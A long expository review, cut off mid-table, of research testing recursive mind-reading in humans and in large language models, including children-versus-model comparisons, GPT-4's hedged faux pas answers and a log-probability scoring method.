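O'Grady and colleagues suspected that the old task underestimated people's ability. They wrote four new stories with questions up to the eighth order, and filmed both the stories and the questions in two forms, one acted out and one told by a narrator. The 66 students who took part chose the correct video from two about 90% of the time. As the order rose, their accuracy hardly fell, but they became less confident on the questions about minds.

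If people can manage eight orders, the limit at five must have come from faults in the older test. But van Duijn found that participants could use shortcuts in the new test too. One of its deepest questions asks them to choose between two long statements about what Megan wants Lauren to know about what Stephen knows, and so on. The statements differ in whether Megan is going to tell Lauren. The acted story ends with Megan announcing that she will tell Lauren that night, so participants can choose correctly if they remember the last line.

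Wilson, Hruby and colleagues (2023), in *Is Recursive “Mindreading” Really an Exception to Limitations on Recursive Thinking?*, made the problem more precise by asking what would happen if a participant followed only part of a chain, starting from either end. For one question with nine nested mental states, from a 2017 study by Oesch and Dunbar, 14 of the 16 possible partial chains lead to the correct answer. More than half of the questions in that study and in O'Grady and colleagues' have similar problems. The fifth-order statement about the surprise party does too, because someone who gets no further than "Leila thinks that Omar does not know about the party" will correctly answer "true" without considering Jonas.

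Wilson and colleagues also worked out how fast the possibilities multiply. Suppose there are A people and L things that each might believe, and that everyone in a chain has a belief of their own as well as a belief about the next person's. The number of possible chains with R mental states is then

AL × (AL − L)^(R − 1).

For two people playing hide-and-seek with two hiding places, this gives 4 possibilities with one mental state and 64 with five. With three people and nine mental states, there are 393,216. People could easily get confused by so many possibilities, but the numbers overstate the work involved, because each test question is about one chain and participants can ignore the rest.

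To block the shortcuts, Wilson and colleagues wrote stories in which most partial chains lead to different wrong answers. In one, family members keep moving a child's drawing, and participants have to say where Peter thinks Mary thinks Mum thinks Dad thinks Gran thinks it is. This is a sixth-order question, although Wilson and colleagues call it level 5. Participants chose from seven answers, which lowered the chance of guessing correctly to 14.3%, and the story stayed on the screen so they did not have to memorise it.

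| Experiment | Stories | Conditions | Correct at the sixth order |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 66 people analysed | Oesch and Dunbar's | With or without a bonus for accuracy | 80% |
| First, same people | New | With or without a bonus for accuracy | 17% |
| Second, 30 people | New | No bonus | 15% |
| Second, 30 other people | New | Larger bonus, encouragement and practice on easier questions | 45% |

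People still got 80% on the older stories when they had seven answers to choose from, so lucky guesses cannot account for the high scores in earlier studies. Shortcuts are a more plausible explanation. People without help did little better than chance on the new stories, but those who worked up to the hard question step by step did much better. Given these results and the 90% that O'Grady and colleagues reported, there is little reason to think five orders is a fixed human limit. How far people get depends heavily on the questions and on how much help they have.

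Dunbar's side has some good replies. Oesch and Dunbar had already revised the task in response to criticism, and participants still did well on the new version. They also tested recursive grammar separately. People often did better on nested mental states than on nested grammar, which would be surprising if grammar limited their performance on the task. Mind-reading scores predicted grammar scores, though, so the two may draw on some of the same skills.

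Wilson and colleagues' stories are also difficult for reasons other than depth. Each has five characters, and one was 459 words long. Even with practice and a bonus, some adults failed questions with two nested thoughts, which many children of five or six can answer when the story is simpler. Wilson and colleagues attribute these failures to the larger number of characters, places and events. These details probably also explain some of the drop from 80% to 17%.

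The links with friendship and brain anatomy also need explaining, since a test full of shortcuts might be expected to predict very little. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people who care more about social life may try harder on a test about it. Van Duijn thinks a few good questions may explain the links, because following a long chain of thoughts resembles sorting out a misunderstanding, which people who are good with others do well. He also suggests that some participants are better at guessing which answer the experimenter had in mind, which is itself a social skill.

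## Eleven language models compared with children aged 7 to 10

In late spring 2023, van Duijn and colleagues gave the Strange Stories, the Imposing Memory task and both Sally-Anne tasks to eleven language models and 73 children. It was the first large comparison to use the two advanced tests together. Its scores are now out of date, since de Haan and colleagues found in 2026 that newer models get nearly all of the same questions right. But the researchers took more care than most over contamination, and later studies have tested their explanation of why some models did so much better.

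### Stories in three versions

The researchers used seven Strange Stories instead of Happé's 24. The stories covered a lie, pretend play, a practical joke, a white lie (the girl who wanted a rabbit), a misunderstanding, sarcasm and a double bluff, roughly in order of difficulty. Each story had three versions.

| Version | What the researchers changed | What a good score helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
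| 0 | Nothing | Nothing, since the story was probably in the training data |
| 1 | Surface details such as names and objects | Word-for-word recall |
| 2 | The whole scenario, keeping only the phenomenon (irony, for example) | Recall of the plot |

One double-bluff story is about a game of hide-and-seek. A very smart player can hide behind a tree or in a shed, which is the better but more obvious hiding place, and chooses the shed. As with the captured soldier, the reader has to see that a clever person may do the obvious thing because the opponent won't expect it.

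Training data may help a model even when the scenario is new. Double bluffs and white lies are common in fiction, so the model may have learned from many similar scenes.

The researchers rewrote the two Sally-Anne stories in the same way. They saw no need to do this for the Imposing Memory task, because the version they used was unpublished. Anneke Haddad and Robin Dunbar had written it for adolescents, and the Leiden group adapted it thoroughly for younger children. The adapted version had two stories and 22 true-or-false questions, 10 about nested beliefs and 12 about facts.

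The story of Sam and the stamps shows how the researchers matched the two kinds of question. They assigned level 3 to the statement about what Helen thought (fourth-order if the reader is also counted). The matching memory statement combines three facts: Sam was looking for a shop that sold stamps, he spoke to Pete, and he told Pete he had asked Helen. As in the versions for adults, the memory statement is easier to read.

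In the second story, a girl named Hannah wants to sit next to Ama at lunch. Ama is saving the seat for Abi and probably doesn't know that Abi has gone home sick. Hannah suspects the real reason is that Ama thinks her boyfriend has a crush on Hannah.

### The children and the models

The children came from one Dutch school and one international school in the Netherlands. The 37 children aged 7 to 8 did the Sally-Anne tasks and the Strange Stories, and the 36 aged 9 to 10 did the Imposing Memory task. They worked alone on tablets or computers.

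The table lists the models. Size is the number of parameters, the values that a model adjusts during training.

| Model | Type | Size in billions |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon | Base | 7 |
| LLaMA | Base | 30 |
| GPT-davinci | Base | 175 |
| BLOOM | Base | 176 |
| Falcon-instruct | Instruction-tuned | 7 |
| Flan-T5 | Instruction-tuned | 11 |
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) | Instruction-tuned | 175 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Instruction-tuned | 175 |
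| PaLM2 | Instruction-tuned | 175–340 (estimate) |
| PaLM2-chat | Instruction-tuned | 175–340 (estimate) |
| GPT-4 | Instruction-tuned | Over 340 (estimate) |

The instruction-tuned models got almost the same questions as the children, plus an instruction to answer accurately and briefly. The researchers did not look for the prompts that would produce the highest scores, because they wanted a fair comparison.

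Base models tend to continue a question instead of answering it, which led the researchers behind *Think Twice* (2023), a paper on prompting models to take a character's perspective, to leave them out of their study. Van Duijn and colleagues kept them in and changed the prompts:

- For the Sally-Anne tasks and the Strange Stories, they turned the questions into unfinished sentences.
- Before asking "why" in the Sally-Anne tasks, they gave the base models the correct location. Children and tuned models had to explain their own answer, even if it was wrong.
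- For the Imposing Memory task, they added two solved examples about trivial details. The story now mentioned that Helen was wearing a green jumper, and the example was a statement about a blue jumper, marked as incorrect. After this, nearly all answers began with "correct" or "incorrect", as the researchers wanted.

### How the models did

The table compares the models' scores with the children's averages.

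| Test | Base models | Tuned models other than GPT-4 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order Sally-Anne | Above, except Falcon | GPT-3.5 and both PaLM2 models well above, the others lower | Well above |
| Second-order Sally-Anne | At or below | Only GPT-3.5 above | Above |
| Strange Stories | Below on most stories | Mixed, but mostly close or above | Near perfect |
| Imposing Memory | Below | Almost all below | Above, except on the easiest questions |

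Rewriting the Strange Stories barely changed the scores of GPT-4 and the other four large tuned models. It lowered the scores of the two small ones, Flan-T5 and Falcon-instruct, much more. Memory of Happé's text therefore can't be the main reason the large models did well.

The children's scores fell more than the models' as the stories got harder. As a result, every model except the base version of Falcon beat the children on at least one story. This isn't much of an achievement for the base models, which beat the children only on the hardest stories, where the children did badly.

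Rewriting mattered more on the Sally-Anne tasks. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored above the children on the second-order task overall but well below them on the entirely new scenario. The children averaged only 0.225 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the two models must have scored close to zero on that scenario. However, this was a single story, and a confusing detail in it could have caused the same drop.

Van Duijn and colleagues suggest that the Strange Stories suit language models because books and internet forums are full of jokes, irony and misunderstandings. The Sally-Anne tasks depend more on following what people do and see in a physical setting, which models have less chance to learn from text. This explanation is plausible, but one new scenario for each task is not much evidence.

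The Imposing Memory task was the hardest for both kinds of model, and only GPT-4 did consistently well. The other tuned models did better on the easy memory questions than on the hard ones, while their scores on nested beliefs started lower and stayed roughly level as difficulty increased. Because these models also had trouble with the memory questions, poor mind-reading alone can't explain their low scores on nested beliefs.

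GPT-3.5 did worse on this task than any other tuned model, despite its good results on other tests. In a 2024 summary of the study, van Duijn and colleagues point out that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 beat the children on average across all the tests, but that average doesn't show that GPT-3.5 clearly failed this one. It also combines the scores of two groups of children who took different tests.

Flan-T5, one of the smallest tuned models, scored better as the levels rose and matched the children by the end. There is no obvious reason why deeper nesting should make a question easier. The test had only 22 questions across five levels, each with a 50% chance of being guessed correctly, so the improvement may well be noise.

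### What the children found hard

The children's scores on the questions about nested beliefs fell by about 22 percentage points between level 1 and level 2 and then stayed low. They scored above 85% on the memory questions at every level except the fourth. Van Duijn and colleagues conclude that the children reached a cut-off in nested beliefs that memory does not explain, in line with earlier work.

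These results only partly resemble earlier work. Kinderman's students did well until the questions were very deeply nested, and then their errors rose steeply. The children's scores fell from level 1 to level 2, and further nesting made no significant difference. A child with a limited capacity for nesting should find level 5 harder than level 2, so the result better fits the idea that the children found almost any question about nested beliefs difficult, perhaps partly because of the wording. It is also unclear what the level-1 questions were, because de Haan and colleagues, who reused the test, give nested-belief scores only for levels 2 to 5.

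Oddly, the children's scores on the memory questions fell by about 29 points at level 4 and recovered by about 21 at level 5. The researchers had no clear explanation, but they traced the dip to one of the four questions at level 4, which the children may have found confusing. Even if every child had got it wrong, that question could have lowered the level's average by only 25 points, so the children must have done somewhat worse on the others too. Several of the newer models in the 2026 study also lost points on level-4 memory questions, which makes a fault in the questions more likely.

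### How far to trust the child baseline

The children scored surprisingly low on the Sally-Anne tasks, with 0.45 on the first-order task and 0.225 on the second-order one. Most children pass the first-order task years before age seven. In Wimmer and Perner's original 1983 study, 86% of the six-to-nine-year-olds chose the right location, according to *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026).

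Part of the difference comes from the marking, which gave one point for the location and up to two for the explanation. A child who chose the right location but typed no useful explanation scored 0.33. If 86% of the Leiden children had chosen the right location, an average of 0.45 would mean they earned only about a quarter of the points for explanations.

The children may have earned so few points because they had to type their answers. They read the story on a screen and wrote in an empty box, which takes language skills, patience and some experience with computers. *Theory of mind in language, minds, and machines* (van Dijk, 2025) shows the Sally-Anne task as they saw it, with a series of pictures and captions. The pictures helped them follow the story but not write their answers. An earlier comparison with GPT-3, *Theory of Mind* (van Duijn, de Valk and colleagues, 2023), used a voice-over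 as well as written text for the Strange Stories. In the larger study, only the Imposing Memory task had a voice-over. The older children also answered by pressing a button and could reread the story, so their scores probably better reflect what they understood.

Marking and typing can't fully explain the second-order score. An average of 0.225 is 0.675 points per child, so at most about two-thirds of the children chose the right place, even if none of them earned points for an explanation. The others may have lost track of the story, which is long for a seven-year-old to read alone.

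A model could therefore beat the average child on the second-order task by naming the right place and giving a useless explanation. Scoring above these children is weak evidence that a model understands false beliefs as well as a typical child of that age. The samples were also small and came from only two schools. The researchers acknowledge these problems and say they included the children as a reference point, not to study them.

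Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, use the term "auxiliary demands" for requirements like these, which a test-taker must meet but which are not part of the ability being tested. They recommend that researchers describe such demands and add control conditions to check whether test-takers can meet them. Auxiliary demands also affect the comparison between base and tuned models.

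### Does instruction tuning teach models about minds?

No base model reached the children's average across all the tests, and only large instruction-tuned models came close to it or exceeded it. Van Duijn and colleagues explain this by a parallel with human development. Children learn to consider what other people know and want because others reward them for cooperating in conversation and may exclude them if they don't. Instruction tuning similarly rewards helpful responses and penalises unhelpful ones, so it may improve a model's ability to take another person's perspective into account, which theory-of-mind tests depend on.

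Base models may have had the same abilities as tuned models but been unable to use them in these tests, a rival explanation that the researchers take seriously. They cite evidence that models acquire most of their abilities before tuning, which then teaches them to apply those abilities and answer in the expected form. They also suspect that the format kept base models from using their knowledge of the Strange Stories, and that the long prompts of the Imposing Memory task made this problem worse. If so, tuning could produce much of the gap without teaching a model anything about other people's perspectives.

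Some of the study's results support this rival explanation. On the first-order Sally-Anne task, three of the four base models beat the children once the researchers had turned the question into an unfinished sentence, though the correct location in the "why" prompt must also have helped. GPT-3, a tuned model, did badly on the Sally-Anne tasks, although Michal Kosinski had reported much better results for it. The researchers think the results differed because Kosinski let the model complete a sentence, while they asked it open questions. If they are right, changing the format was enough to make a tuned model look incompetent.

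Other results are harder to explain by format. The base models gave properly labelled answers on the Imposing Memory task and still scored below the children. The models that did badly on closed questions also did badly on open ones, so poor written explanations alone don't account for the base models' low scores. Prompt length might explain the Imposing Memory scores. Whatever the cause, that task provides little evidence that tuning helps, because most of the tuned models failed it too.

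The study could not separate the two explanations, because the base and tuned models also differed in size, maker and training data. Falcon was the only model tested in matching base and tuned versions. Unlike the base version, the tuned version failed every second-order Sally-Anne question. This result is weak evidence because it comes from one small model, but it is the opposite of what the cooperation account predicts.

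Two later studies avoided the format problem by giving base and tuned models the same unfinished sentences. Both used 192 short passages based on 12 false-belief stories. In half, the character is away when someone moves an object, and in the other half the character sees it happen. The researchers compared the probabilities a model assigned to the two locations as the next word, so the model did not have to follow an instruction or explain anything.

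In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested 41 models this way. Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in model size, but tuning made no significant difference. The best model scored 74.5%, compared with about 83% for people. The top performers included both the base and tuned versions of the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2.

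Kouwenhoven and colleagues, who include van Duijn, tested the cooperation account directly on 17 models. They found a modest benefit from instruction tuning, about enough to raise a 50% chance of a right answer to 58%. They analysed individual answers, while Trott and colleagues compared the models' average scores, which may be why only Kouwenhoven and colleagues detected the benefit.

The benefit also depended on how the question was worded. When a passage ended with a phrase like "John thinks the book is in the", models tended to choose the old location, even if John had seen someone move the book. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that models learn this from ordinary usage, because people often say "thinks" when they doubt that something is true. The largest OLMo 2 model already showed this tendency before any tuning. On questions with "thinks", it was right 98% of the time when the character's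 belief was false, but only 35% when it was true.

If tuning taught models to follow another person's perspective, it should improve their answers whether or not that person is mistaken. In the OLMo 2 family, tuning somewhat improved the smaller models' answers about false beliefs. It had no effect on most answers about true beliefs, and it made the largest model worse at them. Kouwenhoven and colleagues call the answer to their question "nuanced", which seems to overstate the support for the cooperation account. Most of the ability to answer simple false-belief questions seems to be present before tuning, as do some of the recurring errors.

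The Strange Stories may be different because they are about what speakers mean. *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines* (2025) reports that base models already have some skill at inferring a speaker's intentions, and that tuning markedly improves it. This makes the cooperation account more plausible for these stories, though the improvement could also come from training on many kinds of conversation. Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested only first-order false beliefs, and they list both the Strange Stories and the Imposing Memory task among the tests on which models have not yet been shown to perform reliably.

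## GPT-4 and adults on Strange Stories and faux pas

Van Duijn and colleagues compared language models with children, who lost points partly because they had to type their answers. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) compared models with adults. They gave five tests (Strange Stories, false belief, irony, hints and faux pas) to three models from 2023: GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B, an openly available model from Meta.

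GPT-4 did at least as well as the adults on every test except faux pas. LLaMA2-70B, otherwise the weakest of the three models, got almost every faux pas question right. Two follow-up experiments suggest that both models' faux pas scores were misleading.

### Fifteen sessions and fifty adults

Each model took each test 15 times, in a new chat each time. About 50 adults took each test, 250 in all. The researchers recruited and paid them online, and all were native English speakers aged 18 to 70. Across the whole study, the researchers excluded 13 people who either had not answered the questions or seemed to have used a language model.

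The fifteen GPT-4 sessions all used the same model, and its answers differ mainly by chance, so the sessions are not equivalent to fifteen people. The comparison can show that GPT-4 reliably outscores most adults on these stories, but more sessions would not make the stories more representative.

The Strange Stories test had eight published mental-state stories and four new ones, which always came last. Answers earned two, one or no points, as in White and colleagues' guide. The supplement to *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* gives examples for the story about Simon, who lies about where he has hidden his brother Jim's ping-pong paddle. One answer explained that Jim can't trust Simon, so he has to check both places. It earned only one point because it missed that Jim can work out from Simon's habit of lying that the paddle is in the cupboard. The shorter answer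 "Jim knows that Simon lies" would earn two, so longer answers don't always score higher.

All the stories in a test appeared in the same chat, so a model could have learned from the earlier ones. GPT-3.5 did better on the later Strange Stories, but this improvement disappeared when the researchers repeated the test with the stories in random order. This suggests that the later stories were just easier for it.

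### GPT-4 beats the adults on the Strange Stories

The table compares the models with the adults on the published stories. The number in brackets is the effect size r, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the two sets of scores overlap less.

| Model | Strange Stories | Faux pas |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Above adults (0.60) | Below (0.55) |
| GPT-3.5 | No significant difference (0.24) | Below (0.72) |
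| LLaMA2-70B | Below (0.41) | Above (0.44) |

An r of 0.60 is large, but it does not show how many points separated GPT-4 from the adults. The paper also reports a value of 0.13, labeled Z. A Z that small could not be statistically significant, so 0.13 is probably the difference in score on a scale from 0 to 1, or about two of the 16 points available on the published stories.

Adults could easily lose two points by answering two stories vaguely, and people paid to take online surveys may explain themselves less fully than a chatbot does. But one-point answers were infrequent, so adults probably lost some points on answers that scored zero. GPT-4 seems to have explained these stories slightly better than a typical adult in the study, on a test that was easy for both.

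No model did significantly worse on the new stories than on the published ones. This fits van Duijn and colleagues' finding that rewriting the stories hardly affected the large tuned models. The evidence is weaker for GPT-3.5, because its Bayes factor was 1.46, which means the data slightly favour a difference between the two sets of stories over no difference. GPT-4's scores varied too little to calculate a Bayes factor.

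### The faux pas test

To recognise a faux pas, a reader has to understand both that the speaker doesn't know or has forgotten an important fact and that the remark hurts the listener. Valerie Stone and colleagues published a faux pas test in 1998 for adults with frontal lobe damage. Simon Baron-Cohen and colleagues published a version for children in 1999, which they used to study autism. Strachan and colleagues took ten stories from the children's version and wrote five more.

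In one story, Jill has moved into a new house and has just put up some new curtains. Her best friend Lisa comes round, calls the curtains horrible and says she hopes Jill will get new ones. Participants answer four questions:

| Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| Did anyone say something they should not have said? | Yes, in every story |
| What did they say? | Lisa's remark about the curtains |
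| A question about the events of the story | Depends on the story |
| Did Lisa know that the curtains were new? | No, in every story |

Under the original rules, a participant has to answer all four questions correctly to get credit for a story. Strachan and colleagues counted only the last question, because some people had answered "no" to the first on the sensible grounds that a speaker who didn't know the facts had done nothing wrong. When the researchers applied the original rules as a check, the adults scored lower but still did better than both GPT models and worse than LLaMA2-70B.

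GPT-4 scored far below the adults, and GPT-3.5 scored lower still. If the values labelled Z are again differences in score, the gaps were about 40 and 80 percentage points. LLaMA2-70B had a perfect score in 14 of its 15 sessions. The order was the same on the new stories, though people scored slightly higher on them than on the published ones and GPT-3.5 scored lower.

Both GPT models answered correctly that the listener would be hurt, and sometimes explained why in detail. They lost their points on the last question, usually by answering that the story did not make clear whether the speaker knew. Only two of 349 responses stated that the speaker did know.

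### Three explanations for GPT-4's failure

Strachan and colleagues considered three reasons why GPT-4 might have answered this way:

- **Failure of inference:** GPT-4 can't work out what the speaker knew. The story never mentions that it is rude to insult someone's new curtains, so the reader has to supply this from general knowledge, which the model may be unable to do.
- **Buridan's ass:** GPT-4 can generate the right explanation but can't tell whether it is more likely than the others. The name comes from a donkey that starves because it can't choose between two equally good bales of hay.
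- **Hyperconservatism:** GPT-4 can identify the most likely explanation, but its answers do not commit to it because the story leaves some doubt.

The researchers re-marked the answers more generously, giving credit to any that mentioned the speaker's ignorance as a possibility, even alongside others. Scores rose only slightly. Most of the uncertain answers had apparently just pointed out that the information wasn't in the story.

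### Asking what is more likely

In the first follow-up experiment, the researchers changed the last question from whether Lisa knew that the curtains were new to whether it was more likely that she knew or didn't know. If GPT-4 could not make the inference, it should still fail. If it could not rank the explanations, it should present them as equally plausible. If it was only being cautious, it should now give the right answer.

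GPT-4 gave the right answer for all 15 stories in all 15 sessions. GPT-3.5 also did much better, though it needed a follow-up question for about 3% of the stories and failed to recognise the faux pas in about 9%. A model that could not rank the explanations would be very unlikely to guess all 225 answers correctly.

This result seems to support the caution explanation, but the new question had the same weakness as the old one. The correct answer was always that the speaker probably didn't know, so a model could get a perfect score by giving that answer regardless of the story.

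The models' explanations did not remove this doubt, because many were circular, according to the supplement. One response, for example, explained that Lisa probably didn't know the curtains were new because she had made the remark without realising that Jill had just bought them. Few responses gave a full explanation that considered what the speaker would have done if they had known.

### Changing what the speaker seems to know

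The second follow-up experiment used six new stories, each with three possible endings. In one story, Michael was an awkward boy at school who spent his time alone writing poetry. He is now confident and sociable. At a school reunion he meets Amanda, who was in his English class, and she says one of three things:

- **Faux pas:** She describes an awkward boy who wrote poetry and hopes he isn't there tonight.
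- **Neutral:** She asks where the bar is.
- **Knowledge implied:** She asks Michael whether he still writes poetry.

The question is whether Amanda more likely knew or didn't know that Michael was the boy from her class. Someone who follows the story should mostly choose "didn't know" for the first ending and "knew" for the last, while someone who always presumes ignorance will choose "didn't know" for every ending.

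The researchers recruited 900 people, and each person read one story with one ending. Each model answered every version 15 times in separate chats, giving 90 answers for each type of ending.

People, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 passed this check. Compared with the neutral ending, they chose "didn't know" more often after the faux pas and "knew" more often when the remark implied knowledge. LLaMA2-70B also chose "didn't know" more often after the faux pas, so it made some use of what the speaker said. But its answers did not differ significantly between the neutral ending and the one that implied knowledge.

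The bias is clearer in the answers to the first question, whether anyone had said something they should not have. The table gives the share of "yes" answers.

| | Faux pas | Neutral | Knowledge implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 19% | 30% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 15% | 28% |
| GPT-3.5 | 100% | 71% | 88% |
| LLaMA2-70B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

LLaMA2-70B reported an offensive remark in every story, even when Amanda had only asked for directions to the bar. A model that always reports a faux pas and tends to answer that the speaker didn't know will score very well on a test in which every story contains one, so its perfect scores are poor evidence that it understood the stories better than the adults did. Strachan and colleagues call its superiority "illusory", which seems fair. The finding that its answers didn't change when a story implied the speaker knew is less certain than the table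 suggests, because the Bayes factor for that comparison was 0.56, which is only weak evidence of no difference.

GPT-4 declined to choose most often on the neutral stories, which gave the least information. It did so in 42 of 90 answers, compared with 6 after a faux pas and 17 when the remark implied knowledge. People were unsure much less often, in 28 of 303 answers to the neutral stories and never when the remark implied knowledge. GPT-4 seems to require more evidence than people do before choosing an answer.

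The two experiments provide good evidence that GPT-4 could infer what the speakers knew. Testing 900 people makes the human averages fairly precise, but six stories are a small sample of the ways people commit a faux pas, so more stories would strengthen the evidence.

### Is "not enough information" a wrong answer?

GPT-4's answer about the curtains is correct if the story is read literally, because the story doesn't say whether Lisa knew they were new. She may have known and been tactless, or been teasing her best friend. Readers conclude that she didn't know because she talks as if the curtains were old, and because friends are rarely that cruel on purpose. These reasons make it likely but not certain that she didn't know.

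Most people still answer "no", presumably because they take the question to be about what probably happened. People usually talk about one another in terms of what is probable, and readers also expect a writer to have included the new curtains for a reason. But participants are not told to answer on this basis. In Rachel Brown's version of the Imposing Memory task, participants had to choose "false" whenever the story did not give enough information to decide. A participant who followed the same principle here would not conclude either that Lisa knew or that she didn't. The marking therefore depends partly on an unstated convention about how much evidence an answer needs.

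Social understanding arguably includes knowing this convention, so saying GPT-4 made no mistake would be too generous. If someone asks a chatbot whether a friend meant to hurt them, answering "it is unclear" does not help much. But giving that answer is a different failing from being unable to see that the friend probably didn't know, and the original score does not distinguish between the two.

Strachan and colleagues suggest that people dislike uncertainty about others and try to resolve it because they have to decide how to act, whereas a language model has no such need. They also suggest that GPT-4's caution may come from training meant to stop it making things up. This is plausible, but they did not compare GPT-4 with a version that lacked this training. LLaMA2-70B was also instruction-tuned and showed no such caution, so instruction tuning does not always have this effect.

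Changing the instructions may be enough to overcome much of the caution. Holl-Etten, Schnaderbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 in November 2023 on the adult version of the faux pas test. They told the models to choose the single most likely answer, keep it short and put themselves in the characters' position. GPT-4 scored 92% in both English and German, close to adults' 95% in an earlier study. Holl-Etten and colleagues interpret its score in Strachan and colleagues' study as only about 60%.

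The instructions can't fully explain this difference. Holl-Etten and colleagues gave points for six questions per story, including easier ones such as who had made the remark. They also recorded expressions of uncertainty separately instead of marking uncertain answers wrong. About 36% of GPT-4's English answers contained a word such as "maybe", despite the instruction to choose one answer. The adult version includes ten control stories without a faux pas, but the 92% covers only stories with one, so it can't rule out the kind of bias that LLaMA2-70B had.

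### Faux pas and newer models

Later studies mostly use multiple-choice questions, which are easier to mark. *ToMBench* (2024), a collection of theory-of-mind questions in Chinese and English, includes 560 questions about 140 newly written faux pas stories. Many of these questions have only two possible answers, so a guess is more likely to be right. The graduate students who provided the human baseline got 80.4% right.

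Newer models score at about the same level. *TimeHC-RL* (2025), a paper on training models in social reasoning, reports scores between 77% and 83% on these questions for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and several models from the GPT-4, Claude and Qwen families. A lead of two or three points over the students doesn't mean much. The people who wrote the questions eventually agreed on 98% of the answers, but the students disagreed with them about one time in five. Some of the questions may therefore be matters of opinion, and a model may score higher than people because its opinions are closer to those of the question writers.

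Results on another set of questions were lower and less consistent. *UniToMBench* (2025) reports that GPT-4o got 65% of its faux pas questions right, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini got 74%. With a prompt that made the models take a character's perspective first, GPT-4o rose to 71% and GPT-4o-mini fell to 65%. Because the prompt changed which model scored higher, the test is not a good basis for ranking them.

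The most recent results come from *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026), which tested 22 models, including GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max. It grouped faux pas with lies, jokes and sarcasm as tasks about non-literal communication. Most scores in this group were between 80% and 95%, so faux pas no longer seems to be an exceptional weakness. However, GPT-5.1 generated most of the stories and questions, which people then checked. Stories by a language model may be more predictable than stories by people, and easier for other models.

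Multiple-choice questions also can't show whether newer models are still as cautious as GPT-4 was, because they push the model to commit to an answer, as the question about what was more likely did. A better check would be to ask newer models the original open question about what the speaker knew, using stories with and without a faux pas. None of these later studies did that, and de Haan and colleagues, who gave newer models the Strange Stories, did not give them a faux pas test.

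## A new test of nested beliefs for models and 29,000 adults

Most Strange Stories and faux pas stories involve only a few nested thoughts. To see how many language models can follow, Street and colleagues wrote a new test based on the Imposing Memory task and gave it to five models and more than 29,000 British adults. Robin Dunbar, who helped create the original task, is a co-author.

The study's statistical test found no significant difference between GPT-4 and adults on sixth-order statements. Its most striking claim is nevertheless that GPT-4 outperformed adults at that order, and Hu and colleagues repeat this claim in their review.

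### Seven stories and 140 statements

The researchers named the test MoToMQA, short for Multi-Order Theory of Mind Question & Answer. It has seven stories of about 200 words, each with three to five characters, on subjects such as rivalry at work, an affair, a death and parents' worries about their children. Each story comes with 20 statements to judge as true or false:

- Ten are about mental states, with one true and one false statement at each order from 2 to 6.
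- Ten are about facts, with one true and one false statement at each level from 2 to 6. The level is the number of simple facts that the statement combines.

This design corrects two faults in Rachel Brown's post-office story. Someone who always answers "false" scores 50% at every order, and even the highest-order statements about minds have matching factual statements.

The researchers first tried the test on 1,440 people, about ten per statement. Participants did badly on 17 statements. Based on the participants' explanations, the researchers concluded that ambiguity could have caused the poor results on 15 of these, so they reworded 14 statements and one story. They left the other two statements, one second-order and one fourth-order, unchanged because the explanations suggested that participants hadn't been paying attention.

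The main survey, in April 2023, collected 29,259 responses from people aged 18 to 65 whose first language was English. Each person read one story and judged one statement, so nobody could improve with practice. But unlike the 1998 study of students, this design can't show how many orders any one person can follow.

### Reading an answer from probabilities

The models did not have to write out an answer. Instead, the researchers compared the probabilities that each model assigned to "true" and "false" as the next token. Each word has three common spellings ("True", "true" and "TRUE", for example), which are different tokens, so the researchers added them up:

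P(true) = (e^x₁ + e^x₂ + e^x₃) / (e^x₁ + e^x₂ + e^x₃ + e^y₁ + e^y₂ + e^y₃)

The x values are the logarithms of the probabilities of the three spellings of "true", and the y values are those for "false". Raising e to the power of a log probability turns it back into an ordinary probability, so the formula divides the total probability of "true" by the total probability of both words. The researchers counted the answer as "true" if the result was above 50%, and as "false" otherwise.

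Suppose a model assigns these probabilities:

| Spelling | "True" | "False" |
|---|---|---|
| First letter capitalised | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Lower case | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| All capitals | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Total | 0.36 | 0.44 |

P(true) is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.44) = 0.45, so the answer counts as "false", even though the most probable single token is "True". The remaining 0.20 belongs to other tokens, which the formula ignores. When the researchers took the most probable of the six tokens instead of adding up the spellings, GPT-4's total changed by only one answer out of 560.

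The method needs no rater and works with both base and tuned models. *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (2024) compared it with prompting on a different task, judging which events are plausible. Probabilities gave more consistent results across models than prompting did.

However, the probabilities may not match what a model would write. *My Answer is C* (2024) found large mismatches between the two in instruction-tuned models answering multiple-choice questions, and warned especially about sensitive topics, where a model may refuse to answer. Refusals are less likely with stories like these, so the problem may be smaller here. Comparing GPT-4's probabilities with its written answers would still have been useful.

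The method also prevents a model from working through a story before answering, so the scores reflect its immediate answers. Because the method requires access to the probabilities, the researchers could not test Google's Gemini.

### GPT-4 matches adults overall

Each model judged every statement under four conditions. The prompt was either the full text that people saw or a simplified version, and the question was worded either "true or false" or "false or true". There were also four conditions for people. The question used the same two word orders, and the story either stayed on the screen or disappeared before the question.

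About 50 people responded to each statement in each condition. The researchers used the majority's answer for each statement, so the human scores below are those of a majority vote, not of a typical adult.

The number of trials at each order is therefore:

- 7 stories × 2 statements = 14 statements
- 14 statements × 4 conditions = 56 trials

The table shows how many trials GPT-4, the adults and Flan-PaLM, an instruction-tuned model from Google, got right.

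| Statements | GPT-4 | Flan-PaLM | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 2 | 56 (100%) | 56 (100%) | 54 (96%) |
| Order 3 | 53 (95%) | 53 (95%) | 52 (93%) |
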